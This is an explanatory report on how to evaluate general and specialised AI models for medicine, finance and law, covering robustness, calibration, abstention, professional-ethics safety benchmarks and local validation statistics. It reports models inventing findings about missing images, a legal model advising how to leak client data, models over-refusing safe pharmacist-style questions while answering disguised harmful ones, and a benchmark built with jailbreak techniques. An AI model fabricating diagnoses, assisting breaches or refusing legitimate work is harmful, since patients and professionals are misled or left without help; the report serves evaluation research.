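Each study took its real questions from users of one kind of product, a hospital's version of ChatGPT in the *Nature Medicine* study and OpenEvidence in Feng and colleagues' study. Physicians may use the two for different things. Adam Rodman, another expert Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, each study's questions may have suited the system that performed best in it.

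The choice of questions cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also beat the general models when Feng and colleagues' physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions. In the *Nature Medicine* study, it had scored at least 14 points below every general model on the same benchmark. That study used a panel of AI models to score the answers, whereas Feng and colleagues asked physicians to choose between two answers. But AI judges do not always favour general models, since the three that Feng and colleagues used to compare answers to the OpenEvidence questions generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. Feng and colleagues also tested newer versions of GPT and Claude, and OpenEvidence may have changed too.

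Neither study shows whether medical training helps, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate have not published which base models they use or how they adapted them. A clinical tool might do well because of its document search or the way it presents answers. In Feng and colleagues' study, the clinical tool's biggest advantage was the quality of its sources, which a search of selected medical literature could provide without extra training.

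### When specialisation pays

Most of these results are compatible, because a specialised model can outperform its own base model and still do worse than the best general model. In Warner and colleagues' study, MedGemma, the medically trained version of Gemma 3 27B, had a win rate 0.041 higher than Gemma's. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the top general model on those tests, led Gemma by 0.202, so the medical training closed only about a fifth of the gap. The best general models also outperformed BloombergGPT, at least on public tasks, because they improved so quickly after its release.

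A newer general model can outperform a specialised one of similar size. Baichuan-M2 beat its base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, but scored 0.552 on tests with checkable answers, just below the newer Qwen3 30B-A3B at 0.559. It still scored higher on open-ended tasks, with 0.476 against 0.413, so its medical training retained some value. A developer that specialises a model has to repeat at least some of the work whenever a better base model appears.

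Specialisation has a better chance of beating every general model when the base model is already among the best. Tang and Yang's finance-adapted embedding model, Fin-E5, is an example. Its base model, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, already led their financial ranking in 2024. Extra training raised its average on their financial benchmark from 0.6475 to 0.6767, the best result they report. The best embedding models can be small enough for a university group to train, unlike the leading models that write text.

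Fin-E5's training was also close to the test. Tang and Yang started with expert answers to financial questions. For each one, they used a language model to generate a person who might use it, such as a risk manager or a retail investor, then a request from that person and a document that would answer it. Fin-E5 learned to place each request closer to the right document than to similar but wrong ones. The researchers checked that none of this material appeared in the benchmark, but they designed both the benchmark and the training data, so someone else's financial documents would be a harder test.

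Prompting could also affect the newer medical results. Warner and colleagues mostly used each benchmark's standard prompt for every model, while Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model. The standard prompts were not designed to favour medical models, so they would not necessarily exaggerate the benefit of medical training. But some of the general models might have matched the medical ones with better prompts, and a buyer can try better prompts before paying for a specialised model.

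A hospital that cannot send patients' records to an outside company may be unable to use the best general model and need one small enough to run on its own computers. If it is choosing between Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, MedGemma's modest gain over the base model is worth having, even if the largest models do much better. A bank that needs to extract names from thousands of similar agreements may do best with a small model fine-tuned for that task alone, as long as new agreements resemble those it was trained on.

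## Robustness, confidence and refusals in specialised fields

A hospital that has chosen the most accurate model still doesn't know what the model will do when an X-ray fails to upload, whether its stated confidence is reliable, or whether it will help with a request that breaks medical ethics. Like accuracy, good behaviour in these respects may not carry over from general material to medicine, finance or law.

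### Medical questions without their images

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance when the input or the setting changes. Researchers measure it with perturbation tests, in which they alter a question and compare the answers. Some changes, such as reordering the answer options, should make no difference, while others, such as removing the X-ray from a question about an X-ray, should matter a great deal. If a model still picks the right answer without the X-ray, it must be relying on something else.

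In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from three medical and three general benchmarks and gave the questions to Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts did not mention that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and tended to be highest on the medical ones.

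Guessing accounts for some of the accuracy that models keep without images. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions, so a model that scored 75% with images could keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. But guessing doesn't explain all of it, because MicroVQA, a test on microscope images, has five options per question, and GPT-5.1 still got 44% right without the images, compared with 61.5% with them.

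It is less clear that medical tests are more vulnerable than general ones. A new calculation from the paper's counts of correct answers shows that, without images, three of the models kept an average of 63% of their accuracy on MicroVQA, 63% on the medical test MedXpertQA-MM and 64% on the general academic test MMMU-Pro. The yes/no format of VQA-RAD may therefore explain much of the apparent difference between medical and general tests.

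Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a benchmark's questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written, so a high score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. The result does not show that the leading models ignore the X-rays.

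When asked 200 questions about images that did not exist, the models also confidently described the images more than 60% of the time on average, instead of pointing out that they were missing. With the kind of extra instructions benchmarks often include, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro often invented serious findings, such as melanoma or a major heart attack. In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

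*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that the accuracy gained from seeing the image varied widely across ten fields, from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. A model that clearly uses images in one field may therefore answer mostly from the text in another.

### Whether the ranking survives

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. The table shows accuracy on the full and reduced versions.

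| Model | MMMU-Pro (general) | MedXpertQA-MM (medical) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro came first on every version. The other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The swap on MedXpertQA-MM, the medical test, means little, because they were only 0.4 points apart on the full version and 2 points apart on the reduced one. The clearest change in relative performance was on MMMU-Pro, the general test, where GPT-5.1's 8-point lead became a 1.1-point deficit.

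The reduced versions exaggerate the models' dependence on text. Removing questions a model got right without the image also removes easy questions and lucky guesses, and leaves questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the reduced MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

A bad model can also score well on a perturbation test. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) warns that a heavily compressed model may keep giving the same answers because it does not detect changes to the question. For example, a model that ignores most of a patient's history will give very stable answers when someone edits that history. Stability scores are therefore useful only alongside accuracy on the original questions.

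Performance can depend as much on the seriousness of a case as on changes in the input. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions. The tool did best on cases of intermediate urgency. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

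Failures can also cluster around particular questions. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of four models that answered caregivers' questions about children's vision problems and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In one stage, the models recommended the correct course of action in 477 of 480 answers, but clinicians found critical safety failures in eight, at least five of which must have counted as correct. All eight came from two groups of related questions, too few to show whether one model was safer than another.

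### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Keng and Sun define as the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

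Suppose a model answers 100 general and 100 medical questions and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers in each test | Correct on general questions | Correct on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 48 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 20 |

On the general questions, accuracy is exactly 95% in the first group and 70% in the second, so the calibration error is 0. On the medical questions, accuracy is 80% and 50%, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17.

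Now suppose a hospital uses the general test to set a confidence threshold of 90%. It accepts answers at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a doctor. It accepts 60 answers to general questions, of which 3 (5%) are wrong, and 60 answers to medical questions, of which 12 (20%) are wrong. Doctors review the same number of answers in both cases, so the hospital couldn't tell from their daily workload that the error rate was four times as high on medical questions.

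*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A confidence threshold that is too cautious for easy general questions may therefore be too lenient for difficult specialised ones.

### When a new threshold helps

The hospital can solve the problem by changing the threshold only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In the example, AUROC is 0.74 on general questions and 0.67 on medical ones, so the model's confidence still gives some indication of which medical answers are wrong.

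In one legal experiment, a confidence threshold reduced a model's errors even though the model was poorly calibrated. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a pilot study in which GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct holding (a court's ruling on a legal point) and state its confidence. When no correct holding was available, the model still picked one of the options 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models on the same items. Rejecting answers with less than 90% confidence cut GPT-6 Luna's wrong picks to about the same level as using a decision model as a check. But the researchers note that such a threshold has to be found using labelled data, in this case legal questions with known answers.

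A confidence threshold won't help much if confidence is unrelated to correctness. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) studied a system that searches medical literature only when the model is unsure. On the specialist questions of MedXpertQA, the model's confidence was close to random at predicting which answers were right. Raising the threshold then sends more answers for review but leaves the error rate among the accepted ones almost unchanged. Searching every time gave 26.0% accuracy, substantially better than searching only when confidence was low. The paper recommends relying on confidence only in fields where someone has validated it, and searching by default elsewhere.

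The study also tested whether software could recognise the harder MedXpertQA questions as unfamiliar. The software could distinguish them from questions in MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark. But this did not identify which questions the model would get wrong, so a warning that a question is unusual cannot replace a useful confidence score.

A model that does well on average can still be overconfident in particular cases. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was mildly underconfident overall, with 100% accuracy in most conditions and average confidence between 75% and 85%. When moderate signs of Alzheimer's-type disease appeared alongside conflicting information, accuracy fell to 44.4% while confidence remained at 72.8%. Confidence fell so little that it would have given a clinician almost no warning. That condition had only nine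 answers, so the size of the drop in accuracy is very uncertain.

### General and specialised questions compared

Few studies use the same models and method to measure calibration on both general and professional questions. The closest is *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025), in which 12 models were significantly worse calibrated on knowledge specific to one language than on general knowledge. Reasoning models did better than the others. The gap between the two kinds of knowledge supports the idea that calibration gets worse on less familiar material, though the material tested was not medical, legal or financial.

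In law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted cases in which a chatbot reached the wrong conclusion while rating its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. These made up 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. The differences matter to a law firm, but the measure mixes accuracy with calibration. If two chatbots always report full confidence, the more accurate one will have fewer confident errors, even though neither's confidence ratings help identify its mistakes. The study also had no general-knowledge test for comparison.

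The evidence for finance is very limited. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) asked models to forecast real events and scored them with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on financial questions (0.203) as on sports (0.193), but there were only eight financial questions.

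Some results suggest that the effect of the field depends on the model. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) examined how accurately models communicate the likelihood of an event in words. Changing the subject affected most models, but in no consistent direction, and GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected. Communicating likelihood is a different skill from judging one's own answers, so these results are only indirect evidence about confidence thresholds. A buyer can't assume that a newer model solves the problem, because *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models were not always better calibrated, although larger size and more reasoning generally improved calibration.

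Specialised training does not reliably improve calibration. On medical images, *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured an average calibration error of 44.28% for a medical model, LLaVA-1.5-med-7B, and 27.68% for a general model, Molmo-7B. The two models have different origins, so medical training may not be the cause. Keng and Sun made a better-controlled comparison between a general model and a medical model derived from it, and the general model was again better calibrated. However, *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found that medical models were generally better calibrated on simple medical facts. MeLLaMA-13B was well calibrated, while Meditron-7B was overconfident over much of the confidence range. The results may differ because of the models or the tasks, and no study has varied these one at a time.

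### Knowing when not to answer

Many users never see a confidence score, so it matters whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested this with 6,000 difficult factual questions in six fields, including health, law and business. The models could not search for information, and the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

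index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A model that declines every question scores 0. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. The table combines these results with later ones from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Values marked "about" are new calculations from the published figures.

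| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 73% | 43 |

In the 2025 study, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index although two models were more accurate, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored much higher because it knows far more, but when it can't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one about three times out of four. The overall improvement therefore does not mean that newer models are better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know. The lowest rate on the later list, 1%, belongs to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

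The leader on the index also changed with the field. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in both health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should choose a model for the field they need.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, because with about 1,000 questions per field, each index has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. A lead of two or three points in one field would therefore not be reliable. The scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the test ten times, but the repeats used the same questions, so they don't show how the models would do on different ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 also wrote and filtered the questions, which could affect the scores of related models. Still, general ability did not reliably predict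 the index. The older Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, a more capable model overall.

### Requests that only a professional would refuse

Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request. General safety tests mainly cover harms that most people would recognise, such as toxic language or help with an attack. Someone outside finance might take a request to show only a fund's profitable years in a performance report for ordinary marketing, but a financial adviser should recognise it as misleading to clients and a breach of professional standards.

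Field-specific safety benchmarks start from professional codes. *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of medical safety on the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to finance and law, using the codes of the CFA Institute and the American Bar Association. Its benchmark, Trident-Bench, has 2,635 harmful requests: 911 on finance, 887 on law and 837 on medicine. Two AI judges scored each response from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

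Among the 19 models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the strongest general models in all three fields. Open general models often refused at first but then gave partial help. Several specialised models did worst. When asked about leaking client information, DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messaging and anonymous email. But two specialised models, AdaptLLM-Finance-7B and MedAlpaca, did comparatively well on safety.

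Most of the specialised models were small and old, and Hui and colleagues did not compare each one with its own base model, so their study doesn't show that specialised training made models less safe. Two Llama Guard models, which are trained specifically for safety, did much better than ordinary Llama models, and the larger one came close to GPT-4o. This suggests that safety training matters more than knowledge of the field.

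The benchmark has weaknesses. The researchers generated the requests using jailbreak techniques, which get around a model's safety training. Most of the candidate requests came from GPT-4o, which could have raised or lowered that model's own score. Three reviewers had to agree on every item, but they needed only a degree and relevant coursework, not a professional licence. Some of the requests are also questions that a conscientious person might ask, such as whether a doctor may withhold a negative test result from a patient. Gemini answered that a doctor generally may not, and the researchers rightly counted this as safe, although it is an informative answer and not a refusal.

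Trident-Bench gives only partial evidence on whether models rank the same across fields. The best general models were the same in finance, law and medicine. The specialised models were tested only in their own fields, so their rankings can't be compared across fields. Hui and colleagues also chart the average scores without calculating how closely the fields' rankings agree. Refusals could plausibly carry over between fields better than factual reliability, because one round of safety training can cover many fields, while a model needs separate knowledge of each. No one has yet tested this with a large set of current models.

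The right response can also depend on who is asking. A nurse may need to know the maximum dose of a sedative, while the same question from a distressed patient calls for more caution. *MedRiskEval* (2025) therefore tests models from the perspectives of patients, clinicians and general users. Its patient part, PatientSafetyBench, has 466 questions in five categories, including overconfident diagnosis and the unlicensed practice of medicine, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026).

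Excessive refusals are also a problem, particularly for professionals whose work involves drugs, injuries or fraud. Hui and colleagues tested harmless requests and found that the Llama Guard models' extra refusals amounted to less than 0.3%. The results in medicine were more concerning. In *CARES*, Chen et al. (2025) tested models on over 18,000 prompts at four levels of harm, some phrased directly and others disguised or framed as role-play. Many leading models complied with harmful requests that had been subtly reworded, yet refused safe ones with unusual wording. Such a model may block a pharmacist's legitimate question and still answer a dangerous one, so a hospital needs to measure both kinds of error.

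## How to test a model on the field's own cases

Local validation means testing a model on cases from the place and task in which staff will use it. A hospital, for example, has to test a model on its own records and its pharmacists' questions to learn how often the model will miss a drug allergy or block a legitimate question. This takes experts' time, so it helps to decide early what the test is for and how large it has to be.

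### The decision and the shortlist

The task "Draft a discharge summary from the full record, for the treating doctor to correct and sign" is specific enough to test, because it settles which documents the model receives, what a good answer contains and which errors the doctor would probably catch. "Summarise patient records" is too vague. A hospital should also write down what it would do without the model. If doctors now write the summaries themselves, the test should include their summaries.

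A simple rule can serve as a second point of comparison. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested open models on the alerts that banks receive when a name resembles one on a sanctions list. The models passed a preregistered safety test, but only because of an error in the data. The author discovered the error after also running a rule-based program on the same alerts. The models let through about 2% of the listed people whom the program had escalated.

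One general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, so a buyer can use general scores to make a shortlist, dropping models that are far behind and keeping all those close to the top. Practical limits usually shorten the list further. Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland could not send patients' data to outside services and had little computing power, so it considered only open models with up to 24 billion parameters.

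A shortlist from a general leaderboard will also leave out small models trained for one job. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports that a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters outperformed far larger general models on five hospital tasks, including predicting readmissions and insurance denials. If such a model exists for the task, it should be on the shortlist regardless of its general score.

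### Cases, answers and the cost of errors

The cases should be a random sample of recent ones, since people who pick cases by hand may favour tidy or memorable examples. Cases drawn from internal records are also unlikely to be in a model's training data. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that began in Singapore in 2025 and paired 17 organisations that had built AI applications with 16 testing firms. The participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content, and none had a suitable set of test cases ready.

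A random sample contains few rare cases. If 5% of a hospital's patients are emergencies, 300 random cases will include about 15, too few to judge how the model handles them. The hospital can draw 100 extra emergencies and report their results separately, then weight each group by its true share of patients when it calculates the overall score.

Nobody who adjusts the prompts or trains the model should see the test cases. Banks in a trial run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) typically set aside about 10% of their data for a single final evaluation, according to *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025). Removing personal details protects patients but can spoil a test. Lausanne removed them for every task except the one that involved finding personal details.

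Experts should decide on the right answers before they see any model's output, because a fluent wrong answer can be persuasive. Researchers at Sheba Medical Center in Israel tested whether six models could find candidates for epilepsy surgery in clinical notes. *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models* reports that two neurologists reviewed every case and three settled the unclear ones by discussion. For a task with no single right answer, such as writing a discharge summary, experts can list in advance the facts the text must contain and the mistakes that would make it unsafe.

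They should also decide in advance how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose Model A is right in 88% of cases and Model B in 84%, with these errors in every 100 cases:

| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Model B | 16 | 0 | 16 |

If a serious error counts k times as much as a minor one, A's errors total 10 + 2k and B's total 16. B is better if k is more than 3, and a missed allergy is surely more than three times as bad as a clumsy sentence. Staff who set k after seeing the results could, even unintentionally, pick a value that favours the model they already like. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports this kind of difference between models, which had equivalent average scores on 54 cases but were prone to different types of error.

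Every candidate should then answer the same cases, in the system that staff will use. The Singapore pilot required testers to examine the whole application as well as the model inside it, and AI Verify Foundation also required the tester to be an outside organisation. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* recommends testing with the software, prompt, output format and hardware that a hospital plans to use. In that paper, three models of similar size edited admission notes in the same local set-up but differed substantially in how reliably they kept to the required format.

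### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose that A and B, at 88% and 84%, differ in correctness on 12% of cases.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 80% | 8% | 88% |
| A wrong | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Total | 84% | 16% | 100% |

Only the 8% and the 4% help to tell the models apart. A paired test concentrates on these cases, so luck in which cases were easy or hard affects both models equally and largely cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases, which in this example reduces to

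n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the gap between the models (0.04), and V is the variance of the difference between them on a single case. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level), and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (the power).

In a paired test, V is approximately the share of cases on which the models differ, 0.12, so n is about 590. If each model answered a separate sample, V would be 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.24, and n would be about 1,180 for each model. Experts would have to prepare answers for about 2,360 cases instead of 590.

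*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong results. In 590 cases, A alone should be right about 47 times and B alone about 24 times. The test statistic is then (47 − 24) / √(47 + 24), or about 2.7, which is above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Detecting a gap of 2 points instead of 4, with the same 12% disagreement, raises the requirement to about 2,350 cases. Software makes the analysis easy. *evalci* (2026) presents a small Python library that takes each model's result on each case and returns confidence intervals and paired tests.

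The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but five notes about one patient are not. If results for notes from the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, five notes per patient inflate the variance by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and 590 notes give only about as much information as 270 independent ones. Testers can sample more patients or use a standard error that allows for the grouping. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the grouped standard error was about three times the naive one. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which means that a correct interval would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

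A model can also answer the same question differently each time it is asked. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeats take little work when software can check the answers against a key, but much more when a doctor has to read each one.

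### What zero serious errors can show

Comparing average accuracy reveals little about rare, serious errors. Suppose a model makes no serious errors in 300 independent cases. If its true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore cannot rule out a rate of up to about 1%. In a hospital that writes 20,000 discharge summaries a year, that could mean 200 serious errors.

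For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models* tested three models on 30 outpatient cases from an ear, nose and throat department, and asked three consultants whether each answer put the patient at risk. The question is sensible, but even if a model gave no risky answers in 30 cases, its true rate of risky answers could be almost 10%.

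Showing that a model's serious error rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 cases with no serious errors, or about 950 cases if there is one. Few hospitals can have experts check that many cases for every candidate model. They can test the situations in which serious errors seem most likely, such as records with conflicting drug lists. This is a good way to find failures, but the failure rate on such cases will differ from the rate in ordinary use. Where the test cannot rule out a dangerous rate, a person has to check the output before anyone acts on it.

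### Combining general and local evidence

A small local test is noisy, and general scores still help predict local accuracy. Suppose a buyer expects, based on a new model's general scores and experience with earlier models, that it will get 85% of local cases right, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The model then gets 78 of 100 local cases right. The standard error of that result is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or 4.1 points.

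The usual way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by its squared standard deviation:

- general prediction: 1 / 5² = 0.040
- local result: 1 / 4.1² ≈ 0.058

The combined estimate is (0.040 × 85 + 0.058 × 78) / (0.040 + 0.058), or about 81%. Its standard deviation is 1 / √0.098, or about 3 points, which is smaller than either source's alone.

| Standard deviation of the general prediction | Local cases | Weight on the local result | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
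|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 59% | 81% | 3.2 |
| 10 points | 100 | 85% | 79% | 3.8 |
| 5 points | 400 | 85% | 79% | 1.9 |

The 5-point figure is plausible for familiar kinds of task. Zhu's typical prediction error of 0.474 standard deviations is about 5 points if models' scores on the task have a standard deviation of 10 points. But Zhu predicted scores only on public benchmarks. A buyer should give the general prediction a larger standard deviation, and so less weight, if they have no record of how earlier predictions turned out or if the local task differs in form from the general tests. For example, scores on a medical licensing exam poorly predicted how well models extracted facts from long records. If contamination may have inflated the general scores, the buyer should also lower the prediction itself.

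The two estimates may also differ too much to combine. A 7-point gap between 85% and 78% is unremarkable, because the standard deviation of the gap is √(5² + 4.1²), or 6.5 points. A local score of 60%, however, would be about 3.6 standard deviations from the prediction. Averaging would then hide a problem, and the buyer should look for its cause, which might be a faulty answer key, a broken document search or a task that the general tests do not cover.

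The same method works for the gap between two models. Suppose general scores put A ahead by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 7, while 100 shared local cases put B ahead by 4, with a standard error of 3.5. The combined estimate puts B ahead by about 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The probability that B is better is then about 82%, although the local result alone is far from significant.

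### Benchmarks generated from a field's documents

Expert answers are the expensive part of a local test. Sharma and colleagues avoid the need for them by automatically turning a collection of documents into a test. Their software picks out a field's key terms, finds sentences related to them and cuts each sentence off just before a specialised word. A model scores well if it ranks the missing word high among all possible next words. No person or language model has to write questions, and new documents provide a new test if contamination is a concern.

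The researchers checked the method against 281 items they had compiled by hand from a deep learning textbook. Across six models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, with a 95% interval from about 0.91 to nearly 1. But this check covered only artificial intelligence, the field in which the researchers had developed the method. In physics, biology and economics, they compared the method with questions written by Claude. Scores on Claude's questions had a correlation of 0.91 with scores on the textbook items, with an interval from about 0.38 to 0.99. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they differed enough in strength to make high correlations easier to get.

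A hospital could use such a test to find out cheaply which open models know the abbreviations in its notes, but not whether they can write a safe summary. The scoring leaves out the best and worst 20% of predictions to keep outliers from dominating the average. That is reasonable for measuring typical knowledge, but the worst predictions matter a great deal to a hospital. The method also needs each model's full ranking of possible next words, which commercial providers generally do not supply.

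Comparing outputs with reference texts also takes little effort. One Hong Kong bank measured the word overlap between a model's reports on suspicious transactions and reports written by its staff. According to HKMA, the scores rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The model had clearly learned the bank's style, but word overlap is much weaker evidence that the facts are right, because a report with the wrong account number can match the reference almost perfectly.

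### AI judges

AI judges can grade thousands of open-ended answers, and banks are starting to use them for routine checks. HKMA reports that some of the 20 banks in Hong Kong's second trial, which covers 27 uses of AI, are using AI to check the quality of other AI output. AI judges also make mistakes, so experts have to grade a sample of the same answers to find out how often.

Suppose this sample shows that the judge flags 80% of bad summaries, but also 5% of good ones. If it flags 11% of all summaries, the true share of bad ones is

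(0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 8%

The correction works less well for rare errors. If only 1% of summaries are bad, the judge will flag about 5.8% of all summaries, and six out of every seven flags will be false alarms. A small mistake in the estimated 5% false-alarm rate would then badly distort the corrected result. The judge is more useful here as a filter, with experts reading everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes, to find out what it misses. Evaluators must also measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, since it may be more lenient with one model's style.

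Repeated use of the same judge also makes scores harder to interpret. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) describes a system that produces investment-banking documents. Between rounds of AI judging, coding agents revised the system, mostly to fix defects identified in the previous verdicts. Scores can then rise because the documents are better or because the system has been tuned to this judge's criticisms. A final check by bankers on documents from new cases would help to distinguish these explanations.

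### A hospital and a bank

The Lausanne hospital published its local validation, *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, in September 2026. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues tested six open models on seven tasks, using the hospital's own French-language records. The table shows six of the tasks. For tasks scored by F1, 1 means the model found every item and reported nothing false.

| Task | Test cases | Best result among the six models |
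|---|---|---|
| Finding two planted sentences in a discharge letter | 500 | Llama 3.1, F1 of 0.998 |
| Finding personal details | 3,687 | F1 of 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 | Phi-4, F1 of 0.35 |
| Translating discharge letters into English | 20 | Phi-4 |
| Summarising discharge letters | 40 | Llama 3.1, 0.169 out of 1 for overlap with a reference |
| Rewriting discharge letters for patients | 14 | None consistently satisfactory to clinicians |

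The best-performing model differed between tasks, and results on the first task were a poor predictor of results on the others. The planted sentences were about a purple dinosaur, so a model could find them without understanding any medicine. A hospital that had run only this task could have concluded that several models were ready for use. A useful test therefore needs both local documents and the task the model would actually perform.

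An older type of model that had been fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94 on personal details. The comparison was unequal because the six language models received no training or worked examples, but the fine-tuned model is clearly the better choice for a hospital that needs to remove names from records. The general model Phi-4 came first in translation, while Meditron3-Phi4, a medical version of it, came last, and clinicians found invented content in 55% of its translations. With only 20 letters, that figure is uncertain by about 22 points either way, but it is still alarming. The study's main weakness is that its small models were already old when it appeared, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but its method and test cases can be reused.

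Ryt Bank in Malaysia lets customers make payments by typing a request in ordinary language. In *Banking Done Right*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the bank's own model, ILMU, with two GPT and two Gemini models on 2,000 conversations. A language model drafted the conversations and banking experts corrected them. The comparison covered accuracy, speed, cost, language and risk. Compliance experts rated the risk.

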